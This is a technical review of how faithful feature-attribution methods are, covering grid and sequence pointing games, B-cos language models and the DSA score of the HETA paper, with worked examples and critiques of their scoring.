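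The 2023 version added LRP and extended the comparison across layers to seven networks. One configuration of LRP had the best grid scores of all the methods, at the pixels and at later layers. Rao and colleagues suggest that it scored well because it passes back only positive contributions in the convolutional layers and the grid score counts only positive credit, which has little to do with faithfulness. LRP's score changed a great deal depending on how strongly it favoured positive contributions. LRP can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, and one could design an equivalent network in which it credits a disconnected picture.

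### What this means for joined sentences

The doubt about credit in the wrong cell is greater for text. A convolutional network combines information from nearby pixels first and reaches distant ones only after several layers. In a transformer such as BERT, self-attention lets every token affect every other from the first layer on. The same is true of image patches in vision transformers. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) ran the grid game on these models with 250 grids.

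A favourable review might include the sentence "Every visit is like this." The sentence is positive after a line of praise, but if the test places it after "The food was cold", it becomes another complaint, and a good classifier may count it as evidence for "negative". An attribution that credits "like this" for "negative" would then describe the classifier correctly, but the test would count the credit as misplaced. Using only segments that are classified confidently would exclude this sentence if it stood alone, but not a longer positive passage that contains it.

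So credit in the wrong segment of a joined text may be a mistake by the attribution method or a real effect of one segment on another, and the share of credit alone is not enough to tell which.

A text version of DiFull would run each segment through the transformer separately and explain a logit that depends on only one segment. DiPart would be harder to adapt because, after a single layer of self-attention, the features at any position may contain information from the whole text. Restricting a classification head to one segment's positions would therefore not guarantee that its logit depends only on that segment.

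The repeated-class trick would be useful here. An experimenter could join two positive reviews of equal length, disconnect them and explain the "positive" logit of the first. The word-counting method imagined in the previous section would credit words like "lovely" in both reviews and score about 0.5. Gradients and occlusion would pass automatically, as they did with images. LIME could fail if it drew too few samples and gave weight to words that had no effect.

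Non-exhaustive searches of arXiv found no text study that disconnects joined segments in this way. Wang and colleagues cite the grid game as the inspiration for their text version, which also scores the share of positive credit. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019) is the closest text study found, and tests three popular attribution methods on a language task, using a trained network whose behaviour it can partly guarantee. The test does not join texts with different labels, but it can identify some attributions as definitely wrong, including cases where a method ranked the wrong token first.

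## The sequence pointing game for transformer classifiers (2025)

In 2025, Wang and colleagues adapted the grid game to text in a paper on language models that are easier to explain. They join two texts with different labels, run the attribution method for each label, and measure how much of the positive credit for each label falls on its own text. They call the test the sequence pointing game (SeqPG) and describe it as a standardised version of the hybrid document test. One of them, Sukrut Rao, had also led the work on image grids with disconnected cells.

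### Building and scoring a test text

The study uses three collections. AG News contains short news items on four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). IMDB contains film reviews, labelled positive or negative. HateXplain contains social media posts, which the classifier labels toxic or not toxic. The procedure is the same for each:

1. Take the test texts that are longer than a fixed length and cut them to that length: 50 tokens for AG News, 256 for IMDB and 25 for HateXplain. These are close to the median lengths in the three collections.
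2. Run the classifier on each shortened text alone, and keep the text only if the correct label gets a probability of at least 75%.
3. Join two of the remaining texts with different labels, in random order, with a separator between them.
4. Compute one attribution of the joined text for each of the two labels.
5. For each label, find the share of positive credit that falls on its own segment, then average the two shares.

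This produced 500 test texts each for AG News and IMDB. HateXplain is smaller and yielded 269 for BERT, 310 for DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 308 for RoBERTa (a version of BERT with longer and improved training).

In symbols, let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the two segments of the joined text $X$, and let $\phi^+(t, A, X)$ be the credit of token $t$ for class $A$, with negative values set to zero. Then

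$$s_A = \frac{\sum_{t \in S_A} \phi^+(t, A, X)}{\sum_{t \in S_A \cup S_B} \phi^+(t, A, X)}, \qquad \text{SeqPG}(X) = 100 \cdot \frac{s_A + s_B}{2}$$

and $s_B$ is the same fraction with the roles of $A$ and $B$ exchanged. A method's score is the average over all test texts.

Suppose the attribution for class $A$ puts 0.8 units of positive credit on the class $A$ segment and 0.2 on the other, so the share is 0.8 out of 1.0, or 0.80. The attribution for class $B$ puts 0.5 on the class $B$ segment and 0.3 on the other, so the share is 0.5 out of 0.8, or 0.625. The average is 0.7125, a SeqPG score of about 71. Doubling all the attribution scores for one class would not change the SeqPG score, because each share is a ratio. This is useful when comparing methods or models whose attribution scores have different scales.

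As in the grid game, negative credit has no effect. If $A$'s segment also carries −0.7 units, its net credit is 0.1, less than the 0.2 on the other segment, but the share is still 0.80.

### Which problems the controls solve

Most of the steps deal with a known weakness of the 2018 hybrids.

| Step in SeqPG | Weakness in the 2018 hybrids |
|---|---|
| Segments of equal length | One label often covered more of the text, which made it an easier target and tended to decide the prediction |
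| Correct and confident prediction for each segment alone | A sentence took the label of its whole review, even if it was a complaint in a favourable one |
| Both labels explained | Only the predicted label was tested, so a random word scored up to 0.70 on Yelp |
| Share of positive credit | Only the highest-scoring word counted |

The table omits random order because Poerner and colleagues also shuffled their sentences. Shuffling prevents a method from gaining an advantage by favouring one position, such as the beginning of a text, when explaining a particular label.

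Explaining both labels fixes the chance level at 50%, even if the segments differ in length. If a method spreads its credit evenly over segments of 30 and 70 tokens, the two shares are 0.30 and 0.70, which average 0.50. Equal lengths are still useful because they keep the amounts of evidence comparable. A classifier given 70 tokens about football and 30 about interest rates might barely use the second segment, leaving little evidence to credit in an attribution for "business".

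Cutting the texts can end a segment mid-sentence or remove the verdict at the end of a long film review. Wang and colleagues check the prediction after the cut, which excludes reviews whose remaining text is unclear.

### Why attention weights score exactly 50

Let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be the positive credit that a class-agnostic attribution puts on the two segments, and assume that they are not both zero. Since the scores are the same for both labels,

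$$s_A = \frac{P_A}{P_A + P_B}, \qquad s_B = \frac{P_B}{P_A + P_B}, \qquad \frac{s_A + s_B}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Attention weights are non-negative and class-agnostic, so they score 50 on every text, however the weights are distributed. Random scores drawn separately for each label reach 50 only on average. A class-agnostic method with signed scores also provably gets 50, as long as some of its scores are positive.

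A score of 50 for attention therefore doesn't show whether attention finds the important words. The same is true of models that select words first and then classify. Wang and colleagues tested one such model, which its developers had trained on HateXplain using words that people had marked. It also scored 50, as it would have whichever words it selected.

The proof depends on how one counts the markers that a transformer classifier adds to its input, one at the start and a separator after each segment. Attribution methods give these markers credit as they do any other token, sometimes a lot. On one AG News item, Shapley sampling gave its highest score to a separator. Neither the definition of SeqPG nor the instructions that Wang and colleagues published with their code specify what to do with this credit.

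If 20% of the positive credit for each label lies on markers and the rest is in the right segment, the score is 100 when markers are left out and 80 when they count as misplaced credit. Attention weights with a fifth of their total on markers would score 40 if markers counted as misplaced. Attention's reported score is 50 throughout, which suggests that markers don't count as misplaced. But that score has no decimals, while the other methods' scores have two, so Wang and colleagues may have filled it in from the argument above without measuring it.

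The markers may also belong to the segments. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and two segments of 256 use them all, so on IMDB either the 256 includes the markers or some of the text must be cut. If each marker belongs to one of the segments, the proof still holds.

### B-cos language models

The paper's main subject is a kind of model designed to explain itself. An ordinary layer in a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant, called the bias. A B-cos layer has no bias. It scales the weights to length one, which gives $\hat{w}$, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between input and weights:

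$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

The cosine is near 1 or −1 when the input lines up with the weights and near 0 when the two are unrelated. At $B = 1$ the extra factor disappears. If two inputs of equal length have cosines of 0.9 and 0.3, the first produces an output 3 times as large as the second at $B = 1$, about 5 times as large at $B = 1.5$ and about 16 times as large at $B = 2.5$. A larger $B$ therefore pushes training towards weights that closely match the patterns relevant to the task.

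If the extra factor is treated as part of the weights, the whole network reduces to a single list of weights for any given text. Each token's contribution is its embedding multiplied by its share of those weights, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit because there are no biases. Böhle and colleagues had built the same property into CoDA-Net, the network for which they devised the grid game. However, the weights change with the text, so deleting a token may not lower the logit by exactly that token's contribution.

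Wang and colleagues make a B-cos language model from a pre-trained transformer such as BERT. They remove the biases and the activation functions in its classification head, replace its ordinary layers with B-cos layers, and train it on the classification task. They use binary cross-entropy, which treats each label's logit separately, instead of the usual loss, which depends on the differences between the logits. B-cos BERT was about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary BERT on AG News, two on HateXplain, and four on IMDB (89.9% against 94.1%).

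### Scores on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa

The table gives SeqPG scores for ordinary BERT and B-cos BERT. Sequential integrated gradients is a 2023 variant of integrated gradients that moves one token at a time from its baseline and leaves the others intact. DecompX isn't available for B-cos models, and the B-cos explanation in the last row is available in this form only for them.

| Method | AG News, BERT | AG News, B-cos | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, B-cos | HateXplain, BERT | HateXplain, B-cos |
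|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Input times gradient | 45.4 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 47.2 | 53.6 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 64.8 | 19.6 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 66.4 | 60.2 |
| LIME | 80.3 | 79.3 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 59.1 |
| Shapley sampling | 82.9 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 52.1 | 67.2 | 65.0 |
| DecompX | 84.5 | – | 63.3 | – | 66.8 | – |
| B-cos explanation | – | 87.9 | – | 70.3 | – | 77.6 |

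Input times gradient was one of the better methods on the recurrent and convolutional networks of 2018, scoring up to 0.89 on hybrid documents. On BERT it does no better than a method that ignores the label, and it does not do much better on the smaller DistilBERT (46.6 to 53.7) or on RoBERTa (44.2 to 50.6). The scoring rule may explain part of this, since gradient methods on image classifiers can spread positive noise over the whole input while still giving their highest scores to the right region. But Bastings and colleagues found the same weakness on BERT with a planted cue, where only the highest-scoring tokens counted, so noise in the lower scores can't be the whole explanation.

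On SeqPG, other methods applied to ordinary models scored higher than B-cos explanations in two cases, although Wang and colleagues conclude that B-cos explanations are consistently more faithful than the other methods. On IMDB, Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT scored 71.29, compared with 70.27 for the B-cos explanation. On AG News, DecompX on ordinary RoBERTa scored 90.38, compared with 86.63 for the B-cos explanation on B-cos RoBERTa.

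The one-point gap on IMDB is too small to mean much. Scores range from 0 to 100, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50, and the standard error over 500 texts can't exceed 2.2 points, though it is probably much smaller. These BERT figures also come from an early version of the paper, which used $B$ = 1.5 everywhere. A later version uses 1.25 for IMDB, which raised the B-cos score on DistilBERT from 71.95 to 72.68 and lowered it on RoBERTa from 75.83 to 74.05. A change of that size could reverse the order on BERT.

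The B-cos explanation is much faster to compute. It took 0.08 seconds for 100 IMDB reviews, compared with 0.76 for DecompX, 6.8 for LIME and 37 for Shapley sampling. Speed matters for SeqPG because it needs two attributions for every test text.

Scores are lower on IMDB than on AG News for nearly every method, and segment length may be one reason. Suppose a method gives one unit of credit to each of three words in the right segment, and every token in both segments also gets noise whose positive part averages 0.02. With 50 tokens per segment, the noise adds 1.0 to each side, so the right segment gets 4 of the 5 units of positive credit, a share of 0.80. With 256 tokens, the noise adds 5.1 to each side and the share falls to about 0.61, although the method is just as good at finding the three words. The share would stay near 0.80 if the longer segment also had five times as many strong words,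 so the effect depends on how evidence grows with length.

Most methods do worse on HateXplain than on AG News, and length can't explain this because HateXplain's segments are the shortest. A likelier reason is that a post is "not toxic" mainly because it contains nothing toxic, so there may be no correct place for the credit, as with a missing cue. A method that scored 0.90 for "toxic" and 0.50 for "not toxic" would average 0.70, about the level of the better methods on ordinary BERT. Separate scores for the two labels would test this explanation, but the published figures are averages over both.

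### How much of the score belongs to the model

The same method can get very different scores on two models. Shapley sampling fell from 82.9 on BERT to 52.7 on B-cos BERT for the same AG News texts, while LIME barely changed. It is unclear why the two methods differ, since both replace tokens with the same mask token. Sequential integrated gradients fell from 64.8 to 19.6. A method with no information about the labels would get about 50, so 19.6 means credit for each topic systematically landed outside its own segment. That credit may have landed on the other topic or, if credit on the markers counts as misplaced, on the markers.

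The ranking of attribution methods on one model is a poor predictor of their ranking on another. On AG News, Shapley sampling beats input times gradient by 37 points on BERT but by only 4 points on B-cos BERT.

One of the paper's experiments on HateXplain makes it possible to separate the contributions of the model and the method. Wang and colleagues applied the B-cos calculation to ordinary BERT, treating its activation functions and attention as weights fixed for the given text. They also applied input times gradient to B-cos BERT. Together with the usual combinations, this gives four scores:

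| | BERT | B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SeqPG, input times gradient | 47.2 | 53.6 |
| SeqPG, B-cos calculation | 70.2 | 77.6 |
| Comprehensiveness, input times gradient | 19.2 | 44.9 |
| Comprehensiveness, B-cos calculation | 44.9 | 59.7 |

Changing the method raises SeqPG by 23 or 24 points and changing the model raises it by 6 or 7, so most of the advantage on SeqPG comes from the method. On comprehensiveness, the test that masks the highest-scoring tokens, each change alone adds about 26 points, so the model matters as much as the method.

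The B-cos calculation beats the other methods even on ordinary BERT, where the best of them, Shapley sampling, scores 67.2. A developer could apparently get much of the benefit on this collection by changing only the attribution method, without retraining the classifier. The calculation resembles the version of LRP that worked well in 2018, which also treated a network's gates as fixed weights.

Training matters too. On IMDB, Wang and colleagues prepared B-cos BERT in several ways and always used the B-cos explanation:

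| How they trained B-cos BERT | Accuracy | SeqPG |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | 88.4 | 60.9 |
| From pre-trained BERT, the standard procedure | 89.9 | 70.4 |
| With 10 extra epochs of pre-training on Wikipedia | 91.1 | 75.1 |
| With 20 extra epochs | 91.8 | 76.7 |

The score varies by almost 16 points across the four rows, even though the attribution method is the same. With enough extra pre-training, the B-cos explanation scores clearly higher than Shapley sampling on ordinary BERT (71.3). The better-trained models probably recognise the right patterns more cleanly, which gives an explanation more to find. However, accuracy isn't a reliable guide to the SeqPG score. Three epochs of task training followed by two with the B-cos layers gave 90.1% accuracy and a SeqPG of 69.9, while two epochs of B-cos pre-training followed by three on the task gave 89.8% and 66.0.

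When a B-cos explanation scores higher than DecompX on ordinary BERT, it is hard to say which method is more faithful because they explain different models. The comparison is more useful for choosing a model and its explanation together, which is the choice Wang and colleagues have in mind.

### Where perturbation tests disagree

Wang and colleagues also ran comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests on unjoined texts, masking the top 10% to 90% of tokens in steps of 10%. On ordinary BERT, these tests agree well with SeqPG. On IMDB, comprehensiveness and SeqPG rank the six methods in the same order, from Shapley sampling down to input times gradient. On AG News and HateXplain, their rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours and a tie.

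The agreement breaks down on B-cos BERT, as the IMDB results show:

| Method | Comprehensiveness, BERT | SeqPG, BERT | Comprehensiveness, B-cos | SeqPG, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 26.8 | 50 | 32.9 | 50 |
| Input times gradient | 18.3 | 49.4 | 61.7 | 53.0 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | 29.3 | 59.1 | 29.1 | 56.8 |
| LIME | 51.5 | 60.2 | 70.1 | 60.0 |
| Shapley sampling | 58.3 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 52.1 |
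| DecompX | 57.9 | 63.3 | – | – |
| B-cos explanation | – | – | 75.3 | 70.3 |

On B-cos BERT, input times gradient scores 61.7 on comprehensiveness, higher than any method on ordinary BERT, but only 3 points above chance on SeqPG. Sequential integrated gradients ranks last on comprehensiveness and third on SeqPG.

There are two plausible reasons for the result on input times gradient. The method may find the words that matter but fail to connect them with the right label. In an ordinary review, most of the influential words support the predicted label, so masking them lowers its probability even if the method confuses the labels. In a joined text, the influential words of both segments would get credit for both labels. The other possible reason is noise. Comprehensiveness depends only on the order of the tokens, so three strong words at the top are enough for a large fall in probability,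 while SeqPG also adds up hundreds of small positive scores. Applying the 2018 rule to the same joined texts could separate the two explanations, because the highest-scoring word should usually be in the right segment if the problem is noise, but only about half the time if the method confuses the labels.

Which loss scores better also depends on the test. On HateXplain, replacing binary cross-entropy with the usual loss lowered the comprehensiveness of B-cos explanations from 59.7 to 49.2, but raised SeqPG from 77.6 to 79.2 and improved sufficiency from −4.9 to −7.9 (lower is better). Wang and colleagues recommend binary cross-entropy for its better results on perturbation tests, but of their three measures, only comprehensiveness supports this. Some of the difference may come from the predicted probabilities, because models trained with the two losses may not be equally confident. This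 affects SeqPG less because it divides by the total credit.

The largest conflict appears when $B$ varies. These are B-cos explanations on HateXplain:

| $B$ | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | SeqPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 78.6 | 55.1 | 69.8 |
| 1.50 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.8 |
| 2.00 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| 2.50 | 73.6 | 27.1 | 77.3 |

From $B = 1.5$ to $B = 2.5$, comprehensiveness falls by more than half, while SeqPG falls by only half a point. Wang and colleagues say comprehensiveness drops because only a few tokens get scores clearly different from zero at high $B$, which makes the order of the rest unreliable. Comprehensiveness masks up to 90% of the tokens, so it depends heavily on that order. SeqPG is hardly affected, because tokens with almost no credit contribute almost nothing to the share it measures.

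Very sparse explanations create a different problem for SeqPG. If all the positive credit lies in one segment, the other label may have almost none anywhere, so its share is one tiny number divided by another, or is undefined if it has none. Wang and colleagues mention this instability as a possible cause of lower scores.

High values of $B$ also made the model worse in a way that SeqPG doesn't measure. On posts containing the word "black", ordinary BERT predicted "toxic" 53% of the time, close to the true rate of 49%, while the model with $B = 2.5$ did so 74% of the time. An explanation of a biased classifier can still be accurate, so a bad classifier can get a good localisation score, and the score doesn't show that the classifier uses sensible evidence.

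Saloss, which trains a transformer to attend more to words selected beforehand as important, produced a similar conflict on AG News. With RoBERTa, it raised DecompX's comprehensiveness from 50.0 to 61.5 but lowered its SeqPG from 90.4 to 74.2. On IMDB it raised both, and the SeqPG of 74.41 was slightly above the 74.05 of the B-cos explanation on B-cos RoBERTa. The way Wang and colleagues chose the texts may explain part of the drop in SeqPG on AG News.

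### Confident texts chosen with a different model

The filter requires ordinary BERT, DistilBERT or RoBERTa to classify each segment correctly with at least 75% confidence. Wang and colleagues then use the same texts for the B-cos and Saloss versions of that model, although the filter doesn't guarantee that these versions also classify the segments correctly.

The arrangement probably lowers the scores of B-cos models. B-cos BERT misclassifies about 10% of IMDB reviews and ordinary BERT about 6%, so B-cos BERT must misclassify some reviews that ordinary BERT gets right. Suppose this happens with 5% of the segments, and the share for those is 0.3 instead of 0.7. The B-cos score would then drop by 2 points, twice its deficit against Shapley sampling on IMDB. The true loss may be smaller, since the filter removes the most ambiguous reviews, but the bias makes the cases where B-cos wins more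 convincing.

One of the paper's examples is a HateXplain post that complains about racism in America and is labeled "not toxic". At $B = 2.5$, B-cos BERT gives "toxic" a probability of 99.7%, with most of the credit on the word "blacks". Replacing that word with "whites" lowers the probability to 6.8%, so the explanation seems right. If ordinary BERT classified the post correctly and confidently, the post could appear in SeqPG as a "not toxic" segment. An accurate explanation of "toxic" would then score lower for crediting a word in that segment.

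Selecting segments with the model under test would remove this error, but each model would then have its own test texts, and a weak model could score well because only the easiest texts qualified. Using texts that both models classify confidently would avoid both problems but shrink the sample. HateXplain has few posts to spare, since the 269 joined texts for BERT already use 538 of the 1,924 test posts if each post appears only once.

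A threshold of 75% is also fairly low. Rao and colleagues required 99% for their image grids and still found pictures that supported each other's classes. Suppose a business story about Microsoft gives "business" a logit of 5.0 and "science and technology" 3.9, which corresponds to a probability of 75% for "business" if the other two topics are negligible. If this story is joined to a technology story that contributes 5.0 to "science and technology", and the effects add up, the business story supplies 3.9 of the 8.9 units for that label. An exactly correct attribution would give the technology story a share of only 0.56. Such overlap is less likely with sport and technology, the pair that Wang and colleagues use as their illustration. Scoring each pair of topics separately could show how much the overlap matters on AG News.

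The filter also excludes texts that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, so the results give little evidence of how well the methods would work on such texts. Wang and colleagues caution that their automatic measures may not fully capture faithfulness.

Non-exhaustive searches found no other group that has published SeqPG scores, so all the known scores come from a paper that also proposes one of the competing methods. Wang and colleagues released scripts for building the joined texts and scoring them, so others could repeat the test with different models or a stricter threshold.

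### A related test for models that generate text

SeqPG needs texts with class labels, so it does not apply directly to models that predict the next word. For B-cos versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, Wang and colleagues used sentences in which a known earlier word determines the right continuation. In "Katherine can't help", the next word should be "herself", not "himself", and the evidence is "Katherine". The attribution has to explain why the model prefers the right word to the wrong one. Its score is one divided by the rank of the evidence word, averaged over the sentences, so ranking the word first gives 1 and ranking it second gives 0.5.

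One task uses short stories such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The B-cos explanation scored 1.00 on GPT-2 and 0.99 on Llama. Input times gradient scored 0.11 and 0.10, lower than a random ranking, which scored 0.24 and 0.23.

Other methods beat the B-cos explanation on some tasks. In sentences such as "Amanda was respected by some waitresses", where the wrong alternative is "pictures", the gradient norm scored 0.75 on GPT-2 and 0.77 on Llama, against 0.49 and 0.61 for B-cos. The gradient norm's lack of a sign matters less here, as with planted cues. On GPT-2, ALTI-Logit, a propagation method from 2023, also beat B-cos at finding the evidence for "herself" (0.96 against 0.88), but did worse at finding the word that makes a noun singular or plural in "Raymond is selling this sketch" (0.65 against 0.93). The ALTI-Logit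 figures come from an earlier study of ordinary GPT-2, so these gaps, too, reflect differences in both the model and the method.

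## Finding the evidence for a generated answer (2024–2026)

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, rather than for a short list of labels, and picks one. An attribution therefore explains a single token of the answer, usually through the logarithm of its probability. It divides the credit among all the preceding text, including the documents, the question and any earlier words of the answer.

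Localisation tests for generated answers also need a different target region for the credit, because a sentence about plants doesn't carry the label "leaves" in the way that a review carries the label "positive". The tests can use the passage that supports the answer. This assumes that the model got the answer from that passage, but a passage can support an answer that the model got from somewhere else.

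### A story joined to a science passage

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built 2,000 test inputs from NarrativeQA, a collection of questions about stories, and SciQ, a collection of science questions with supporting passages. Each input has part of a NarrativeQA story summary, then a SciQ passage that contains the answer, then the SciQ question. In one example, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm and thinks about her father's death. The next sentence is about photosynthesis, which mainly happens in the leaves of a plant, where chloroplasts capture light. The question is in which part of the plant photosynthesis takes place.

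The attribution explains the first token of the model's answer. If the model answers "leaves", the credit should fall on the science passage, mostly on the few words that give the answer.

To find those words, Pramanik and colleagues prompted GPT-4o and GPT-5 to mark every token in the second segment that is necessary for answering the question, and kept only the tokens that both models marked. The two sets of marks agreed well, with an F1 score of 0.91. Pramanik and colleagues describe these tokens as human-annotated in the caption of their main results, but the only human labels came from two experts, who marked a sample of 200 inputs by hand. The experts confirmed about 93% of the tokens that the models had marked, and the models had marked about 88% of the tokens that the experts chose.

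So the labels are probably a good record of what a reader needs, but they don't record what the tested model used. The annotating models also looked for evidence only in the second segment, so the labels would miss any clue that happened to be in a story.

Joined text is less artificial for testing generated answers than it was for classifiers, because assistants that search for documents before answering often retrieve irrelevant ones along with useful ones. A story followed by a paragraph about plants is much closer to normal use than ten shuffled sentences from restaurant reviews.

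### The Dependent Sentence Attribution score

Pramanik and colleagues score the inputs with a measure they call Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA). It is the credit on the evidence tokens minus the credit on the story. Let $E$ be the set of evidence tokens in the science passage, $N$ the set of all tokens in the story, and $a_i$ the credit of token $i$, scaled so that the credit on the two segments adds up to one. Then

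$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \in E} a_i - \sum_{j \in N} a_j$$

and a method's score is the average over all inputs. Credit on the question doesn't count.

Suppose each segment has 20 tokens and two tokens in the science passage are evidence. The table shows the score for five ways of distributing the credit.

| Where the credit goes | Evidence | Rest of the passage | Story | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
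| Evenly over all 40 tokens | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Evenly over the science passage | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Only on the evidence | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only on other words in the passage | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Only on the story | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A test that measured only the share of credit in the right segment would give the second, third and fourth rows the same perfect score. DSA gives them different scores, so it is stricter than SeqPG or the image grids about where credit falls within the right segment.

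The strictness disadvantages methods that score whole sentences. A method that correctly gave all the credit to the science passage and divided it evenly among the words would score only 0.10. This matters for ContextCite, one of the methods compared, which normally works on sentences. It scored −0.12 on one model, the same score a sentence-level method would get in the 20-token example if it put 80% of the credit on the right segment.

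The chance level also depends on segment length. If the story had 60 tokens instead of 20, evenly spread credit would score −0.73 instead of −0.45. Pramanik and colleagues report neither the segment lengths nor the score of a random attribution, so it is hard to tell how far above chance a given score is.

The paper also defines the counted tokens in two ways. The formula above comes from the appendix, while the main text uses the same subtraction but counts only "model-selected important" tokens in each segment. If the attribution method selects those tokens, the score doesn't use the annotated evidence. Suppose a method puts 0.4 of the credit on the two evidence tokens and spreads 0.3 thinly over each of the other two regions. The appendix version gives 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10. If the important tokens are the method's top two, the main-text version gives 0.40, because the credit on the story no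 longer counts.

The appendix version is more likely than the reading in which the phrase refers to the tokens that GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked. Those two models marked nothing in the story, so under that reading there would be nothing to subtract, and a method with non-negative scores could never get a negative DSA. But attention rollout, which has non-negative scores, got a negative DSA on all four models in the study.

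### HETA and the other methods

The method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, HETA, combines three quantities for each token $i$:

$$\text{HETA}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that reaches the answer's position through all the layers, weighted by the size of the vectors the attention carries. $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the answer's log-probability changes as the token's embedding changes. For $I_i$, HETA masks the token and measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens change. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5. HETA includes curvature because a gradient can be zero even though a larger change to the input would affect the output. The paper illustrates this with a unit that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. However, the curvature is also zero on that flat stretch,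 so only the masking term could help here.

The comparison includes nine other methods. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. Peering compares the model's internal states for the answer with its states for the context, and TDD-backward converts internal states into predictions over the vocabulary. fAML learns which tokens to mask, Progressive Inference uses the model's predictions partway through the text, and ReAgent works without access to the model's internals. SEA-CoT is a technique for chain-of-thought reasoning, and the paper doesn't explain how it yields a score for each token.

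The first four columns of numbers are DSA scores. The last column is span F1, averaged over the four models and also measured on the same 2,000 inputs. Span F1 compares a method's top tokens with the evidence tokens and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3.1 70B | Phi-3 14B | Qwen2.5 3B | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| ReAgent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 | 0.63 |
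| SEA-CoT | 2.92 | 3.15 | 2.77 | 2.85 | 0.60 |
| Progressive Inference | 2.65 | 2.88 | 2.40 | 2.73 | 0.58 |
| fAML | 2.10 | 2.30 | 2.05 | 2.20 | 0.56 |
| ContextCite | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.18 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| Peering | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.22 | 0.52 |
| TDD-backward | −0.31 | −0.27 | −0.36 | −0.29 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 | 0.49 |
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 | 0.38 |

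### Scores that the formula cannot produce

The DSA scores reported in the HETA paper, 4.25 to 5.10, are impossible under either definition. All the quantities in HETA are non-negative, so once its credit adds up to one, the evidence tokens can hold at most 1.00 and the score can't be higher than that.

Methods that assign negative credit can have a DSA above 1. If the evidence has +3 units of credit, the rest of the passage −1 and the story −1, the total is 1 and the DSA is 3 − (−1) = 4. Integrated gradients is near the bottom of the table even though its signed scores could have raised its DSA in this way.

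Pramanik and colleagues may have multiplied all the scores by an unstated constant of at least 5.1, which would change the meaning of the lower half of the table. Integrated gradients' −0.34 on GPT-J would then be about −0.07 or closer to zero. In the 20-token example, a method could get −0.07 by putting 85% of the credit on the right segment and spreading that share evenly within it. Without a constant, −0.34 is only a little better than the −0.45 for spreading credit evenly over all the tokens. Pramanik and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a failure to isolate the tokens that matter, but this may not be true if the scores were multiplied.

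HETA's scores also differ between parts of the paper. On Phi-3, HETA gets 4.25 in the main comparison and 4.85 in a test of running time, while on Qwen2.5 it gets 4.65 and 4.40. The reported variation between runs is below 0.2, too small to explain the gap on Phi-3. The main comparison may have used the faster approximation of HETA that the paper describes as the default. In the running-time test, that version gets 4.63 on Phi-3 and 4.26 on Qwen2.5, almost exactly the main scores with the two models swapped. But it gets 4.52 on GPT-J, where the main score is 4.80, so swapped columns can't be the whole explanation. Another table reports DSA for three collections that don't pair a story with a science passage, where the score is undefined.

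Pramanik and colleagues' results from removing parts of HETA raise a further problem. On GPT-J, curvature alone had a DSA of 2.97, masking alone had 2.74, and the two together, without attention, had 1.68. Adding two sets of non-negative scores and scaling the result gives a weighted average of the two attributions, so on every input the combined DSA must lie between the separate ones. The average DSA across inputs could still drop to 1.68 if the combination usually gave more weight to whichever component did worse on that input, but this seems unlikely.

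The order of the methods is easier to trust than the sizes of the gaps between them. On GPT-J, span F1 ranks the methods in the same order as DSA, except that Peering and TDD-backward swap places. But between fAML and ContextCite, DSA falls from 2.10 to −0.12, while span F1 falls only from 0.56 to 0.55. A reader who saw only the DSA scores would think the methods split into a good half and a bad half.

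The size of HETA's lead also varies between perturbation tests in the same paper. In a standard deletion test on GPT-J, HETA scored 0.60, ReAgent 0.57, ContextCite 0.54 and integrated gradients 0.52. On a variant of comprehensiveness for generated text, using the same collection, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method, Peering, scored 2.05. All the comparisons come from the group that designed HETA, and the DSA scores are weak evidence of how much better HETA is until someone reproduces them on a known scale.

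### Position and the single question

The evidence always comes second, next to the question, so a method that gives more credit to recent tokens scores higher for that reason alone. The table below shows three attributions that depend only on a token's position, using the 20-token example again with the evidence in the middle of its segment.

| Attribution | Evidence second | Evidence first | Average |
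|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all tokens | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Rising steadily towards the question | −0.18 | −0.72 | −0.45 |
| Only on the last 20 tokens | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.45 |

These attributions contain no information about the model, yet their scores differ by up to 0.55 when the evidence is always second. Random order, which SeqPG uses along with equal lengths, would remove the difference. However, preferring recent tokens can't raise a method's score much above 0.10, because it doesn't help the method find the two evidence tokens within the passage.

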